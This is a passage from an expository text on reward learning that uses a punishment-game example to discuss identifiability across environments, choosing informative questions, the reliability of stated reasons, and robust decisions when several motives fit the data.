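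Self-reports may be more useful for learning what people want an agent to do than for discovering their motives. The punishers in Crockett and colleagues' experiment gave retribution a low rating, although their choices suggested that it motivated them. If they were reluctant to admit to retribution because they disapproved of it, their ratings are poor evidence of why they punished but better evidence of what they would want an agent to do for them. If they only wanted to look good to the experimenter, the ratings are poor evidence of either.

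People's assessments of their own values can also change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, according to evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. They compare inferring reward from behaviour to deriving an "ought" from an "is", which David Hume argued cannot be done without further assumptions. A complete record of whom Clara punished would not show whether she approved of her reasons, and even if she did, the people she fined might not.

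## Which further data a learner should request

A few rounds of a different game might show a learner why Clara punishes thieves, but more rounds of the 70-and-50 game would not. Suppose she may value reducing her disadvantage, punishing theft, or both. Each penny of reduced disadvantage is worth α pence to her, and punishing a theft is worth v pence. In the 70-and-50 game, she then gains 20α + v − 10 pence from punishing a thief. The learner can infer from her records that this gain is 26 pence, which fits an α of 1.8 and a v of 0, an α of 0 and a v of 36, or a mixture, such as 0.9 and 18.

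The learner can determine both α and v by also observing how Clara treats a player who got ahead by luck. Punishing that player gains her 20α − 10 pence. She does it only 12 per cent of the time, which implies a loss of 10 pence, so α must be 0 and v must be 36.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If outcomes in a second environment differ in a way that outcomes in the first never do, some wrong reward function fits all possible feedback from the first environment but not from the second. For example, every thief in the 70-and-50 game stole on purpose, so even if Clara ranked every possible outcome of that game, her ranking would not show whether she would also punish someone who took her money by accident.

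### How different the environments must be

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that put some value on keeping their behaviour random. In a single environment, one can assign any value V to each situation and still find exactly one reward function that fits both those values and the observed behaviour:

f(s, a) = (1/w) · log π(a | s) + V(s) − δ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

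Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this leads to situation s′. The sum is over all situations that could follow. Behaviour doesn't reveal V, which has one value per situation, so with ten situations, ten numbers remain undetermined however long the learner watches.

If the learner sees an agent with the same reward function in a second environment, it has two formulas for f. Setting them equal removes the unknown reward and leaves equations that contain only the values. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments fix the reward function up to a constant, which never affects behaviour, if they differ enough that no change to the values in one can offset a change to the values in the other. Two agents with the same reward function but different discount rates can serve the same purpose.

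Environments that barely differ may satisfy the theorem but be useless in practice. In the previous section, one punisher got satisfaction worth 20 pence from every fine, and another got 40 pence, but only when the target learned of it. When half of targets learn, both gain 10 pence on average after paying the fee. If 49 per cent learn, the second punisher's gain falls to 9.6 pence and, with a w of 20 per pound, their fining rate falls from 88.1 to 87.2 per cent. A learner would need about 23,000 decisions in each environment for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change. If no target ever learned, the rate would fall to 12 per cent, and a handful of decisions would usually be enough.

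All these results assume that the reward function stays the same across environments. Whether it does depends partly on how the learner describes the situation. If the learner records only whether a fine took place, the second punisher seems to value a fine at 20 pence in one environment and at nothing in another. The assumption holds only if the learner treats "the target knows" as a situation with its own reward. People may also actually want different things in different settings. A learner can sometimes notice this by finding that no single reward function fits both environments. Cao and colleagues also assume that the learner knows w, the discount rate and how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

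### Choosing which environment to try

Amin and Singh first imagined an experimenter who can make any action lead to any situation. The experimenter offers the agent direct choices between pairs of situations to find the best and the worst. For every other situation, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, which shows how good that situation is. One experiment can test many situations at once, so about 20 experiments would be enough to measure 100 situations to within 1 per cent of the range.

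Nobody has that much control over people's lives, so Amin and Singh also considered a learner who can choose only from a limited set of environments. Their greedy rule picks the environment in which even the agent's least informative behaviour would rule out the most reward functions. They proved that this rule needs only somewhat more experiments than the best possible plan.

They tested an approximate version of it on simulated agents in mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. After 25 mazes, the largest error for any square averaged 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random. The best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5. The simulated agents always acted optimally, but people make mistakes, which would make the task harder.

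Larian and colleagues studied a teacher who knows the reward function and wants to convey it to a learner. Their method first lists every constraint that feedback in the available environments could place on the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new constraints, and chooses feedback within the selected environments the same way.

They used two kinds of grid, one with lava to avoid, and generated 50 layouts of each. Their method used between 4 and 12 layouts on average, depending on the grid and the kind of feedback. In the ten held-out layouts, agents with the learned reward did as well or nearly as well as agents with the true one. Agents did worse when the teacher had picked the same amount of feedback at random. The method also covered every constraint on its list, which is unsurprising because it stops only when it has done so. The main limitation is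 that a learner making requests doesn't know the reward function, so it can't know in advance which constraints the answers will provide and has to choose questions by what it expects to learn.

### Three questions for five motives

Suppose a learner knows that someone has exactly one of the five motives, strong enough to outweigh the fee, and considers all five equally likely. It can ask whether the person would pay 10 pence to remove 30 pence from another player in these invented cases:

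- **Question A:** A computer moves 20 pence from the person to the other player, which leaves them with 50 and 70 pence.
- **Question B:** The other player deliberately steals from a third person while others watch. The person answering has 100 pence, the thief 90 and the victim 50.
- **Question C:** The other player deliberately steals from the person, which again leaves them with 50 and 70 pence. Only the thief will learn of any punishment, and the two will never meet again.

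| Motive | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Punish | Spare | Punish |
| Spite | Punish | Punish | Punish |
| Reciprocity | Spare | Spare | Punish |
| Norm enforcement | Spare | Punish | Punish |
| Reputation-seeking | Spare | Punish | Spare |

Each motive gives a different row of answers, so three answers identify it. Two yes-or-no questions could not distinguish all the motives, because there are more than four motives and two answers have only four combinations.

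We can measure how useful each question is in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of five equally likely motives takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If a share p of the motives predicts punishment, the answer is expected to provide

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Questions A and B each give 0.97 bits of information, because two of the five motives predict punishment in A and three do in B. Question C gives only 0.72 bits, because four of the five motives predict punishment there.

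The learner should therefore start with A or B. If it starts with A and the person punishes, only inequity aversion and spite remain. B would distinguish them, but C would not, since both motives predict punishment there. If the person spares the player in A, the learner should again ask B next. Sparing the thief in B would identify reciprocity. If the person punishes the thief, the learner would need C to separate norm enforcement from reputation. This order takes 2.4 questions on average, the fewest possible with yes-or-no questions.

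People make mistakes, however. Suppose they give the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time. If someone punishes in Question A, the probability of inequity aversion is

0.95 × 0.2 / (2 × 0.95 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.05 × 0.2) = 0.463

The probability of spite is also 0.463, and that of each of the other three motives is 0.024. Mistakes reduce A's expected information to 0.69 bits and C's to 0.49. If all three answers match a row in the table, the probability of that row's motive is between 86 and 94 per cent. Repeating the questions would raise that probability if the mistakes are slips, but not if the person has misunderstood the game.

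### What can go wrong with the questions

A victim with mixed motives can give the same answers as one with a single motive. The victim described earlier, who values closing the gap at 6 pence and harming a deliberate thief at another 6, would punish only in C and so look purely reciprocal. The learner would then wrongly expect this victim to punish a thief who is still poorer than the victim.

Someone with both strong inequity aversion and a strong wish to enforce norms is harder to identify, because they punish in all three cases, as a spiteful person does. Someone who dislikes gaps between any two players, including the gap between thief and victim in B, also punishes in all three. A fourth question, about whether to punish a poorer player who did nothing, would distinguish the spiteful person from the other two, because only the spiteful person would punish that player.

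To measure a mixture of motives, the learner has to find out how much people will pay as well as whether they pay. If the five motives add up and people don't mind being ahead, it needs the highest fee they would accept in five suitable cases, for example A, B and C, a version of B without an audience, and the case of the poorer player who did nothing. Finding each fee to the nearest penny, up to 50 pence, takes about six yes-or-no answers, or 30 in all. That is ten times as many as the three questions, and people who answer 30 similar questions may guess what the learner is looking for.

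Over 40 per cent of participants in the six taking games of Claessens and colleagues never punished. Such people would spare the other player in A, B and C, which matches none of the five rows. From these answers, a learner that assumed everyone has one of the five motives, with a 5 per cent error rate, would put the probability of reciprocity and of reputation-seeking at 47 per cent each. But under those assumptions, only about 2 per cent of people should answer this way. If far more do, the learner should add a candidate for whom no motive is worth paying 10 pence, then ask again with a lower fee.

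Hypothetical answers are less informative when people say what sounds right. If 40 per cent of those who would not really pay in Question B say for this reason that they would, the answer provides 0.28 bits instead of 0.69. In Question C, the problem is that the learner itself finds out the answer. In the experiment by Kurzban and colleagues, onlookers punished more when the experimenter would know. A reputation-seeker who cares what the learner thinks might therefore punish in C and look like a norm enforcer. To avoid this, the learner would have to collect answers that nobody could trace to an individual, but then it could study only groups.

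Finally, motives can change with context. Suppose someone resents being behind when a computer causes it, but thinks only about rules when there is a thief. This person punishes in all three cases and again looks spiteful. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the inference becomes even more ambiguous when rewards can change over time. One of their remedies is to choose the explanation with the fewest reward changes, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding it. This is sensible when preferences are stable for long periods, but here it would wrongly favour constant spite over a switch from inequity aversion to norm enforcement. It would be safer to ask the same question in several contexts and see whether the answer changes.

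### Choices, reasons and beliefs as requests

A learner can ask for other things besides choices. The table compares the main options.

| Request | Cost | Main use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real choice | The fee, the fine and the work of setting up the case | Separating motives that predict different choices | Mistakes, or a wish to impress the learner |
| Hypothetical choice | A little of the person's time | The same, in cases that are hard to arrange | People may describe how they would like to act |
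| Ranking of outcomes | A little of the person's time | Comparing outcomes the person could not choose between | The person may never have thought about some of them |
| Stated reason | A little of the person's time | Suggesting motives that the learner has not considered | Poor self-knowledge or flattering answers |
| Stated belief | A little of the person's time, perhaps with a prize for accuracy | Showing whether an odd choice comes from an odd belief | A belief alone says little about the motive |

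Real choices are usually the most reliable data but also the most expensive. To ask Question A for real, the learner has to let people fine somebody who did nothing wrong. It can reduce the cost by asking about many cases and carrying out the choice in only one, picked at random, as some of the experiments did.

A punisher's stated reason provides much less information about motive than a real choice that separates inequity aversion from spite. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of inequity-averse punishers and 20 per cent of spiteful ones said that they wanted equal payoffs. If both motives are equally likely beforehand, asking for the reason provides 0.12 bits on average, compared with 0.71 bits from such a choice, even with a 5 per cent error rate. Asking six times would not close the gap, because the person would probably just repeat the same reason. Still, asking once takes little effort,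 and the answer can help the learner decide which choices to request.

Beliefs are worth asking about when the case leaves something open, such as whether a theft was deliberate.

Rankings can reveal motives that choices cannot. Clara's choices, for instance, could not show whether she gains from punishing thefts or loses from unpunished ones. The learner could ask whether she would rather see no theft from a stranger or see one and pay to punish it. She would prefer the theft if she gains from punishing, and no theft if she loses from unpunished ones.

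Larian and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their simulations. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations of good behaviour narrowed down the reward most, because each one shows that the chosen action is at least as good as all its alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between outcomes did better, partly because they can rank outcomes that begin from different situations. But the researchers assumed that the person giving feedback never makes mistakes.

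The most informative request isn't always the most useful. Suppose an agent will only deal with public thefts from other people. Norm enforcement and reputation-seeking both favour punishing these thefts, so the agent doesn't need to ask Question C, which would tell the two motives apart.

### Acting while several motives still fit

Sometimes a learner has to act before it can find out more. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend keeping every reward function that fits the data. For each available act, the learner finds the largest loss under any of these functions, then chooses the act whose largest loss is smallest.

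In their example, a learner estimates how strongly Alice prefers one way of driving along a road to another. The reward functions that fit its six pieces of feedback put the strength of her preference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. If the learner chooses the middle value, 0.2, it can be wrong by at most 0.82. If it picks one of the fitting reward functions arbitrarily, it could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true value was 0.39.

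This approach can lead an agent to fine an innocent person. Suppose the agent knows only Clara's records from the 70-and-50 game and must decide for her whether to fine a player who got ahead by luck. If she is inequity-averse, she forgoes a gain of 26 pence when the agent spares the player. If she enforces a rule against stealing, fining the player wastes her 10-pence fee. The agent fines the player because the largest possible loss is 10 pence for fining and 26 for sparing. If it can randomise, fining lucky players 72 per cent of the time limits her average loss to 7.2 pence, whichever motive she has.

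The calculation leaves out the lucky player, who loses 30 pence. If the agent cared about both people equally, it would count a fine as a total loss of 4 pence if Clara is inequity-averse and 40 pence if she enforces a norm. Sparing the player would be better in both cases, so the agent would not need to know her motive.

Preparing for the worst case can also be expensive when the worst case is unlikely. Suppose the agent is 95 per cent sure that Clara enforces a norm, and again considers only her interests. Fining a lucky player costs her 9.5 pence on average and sparing the player costs 1.3, so an agent that always fined to guard against the worst case would lose her an extra 8.2 pence each time, on average. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume the learner has no probabilities for the reward functions in the set. A learner that has reasonable probabilities should use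 them, at least when the stakes are this low.

Even the safest act may carry too much risk, as Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge. The learner then needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee. It could also let Clara decide. If the agent is 95 per cent sure that she enforces a norm, asking her about a single case is worth at most 1.3 pence, which is probably less than the interruption costs her. If it thinks both motives are equally likely, its best guess costs her 5 pence on average, so asking is worth up to that much.

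Her answer would also help with later cases, since asking her about a lucky player is much the same as asking Question A. If the agent expects a hundred such cases, a reliable answer could be worth £5. But deferring to her takes time, and she may not always be available. While the agent waits, it should usually not fine the other player, because it can impose a fine later but may not be able to undo the harm of one already imposed.
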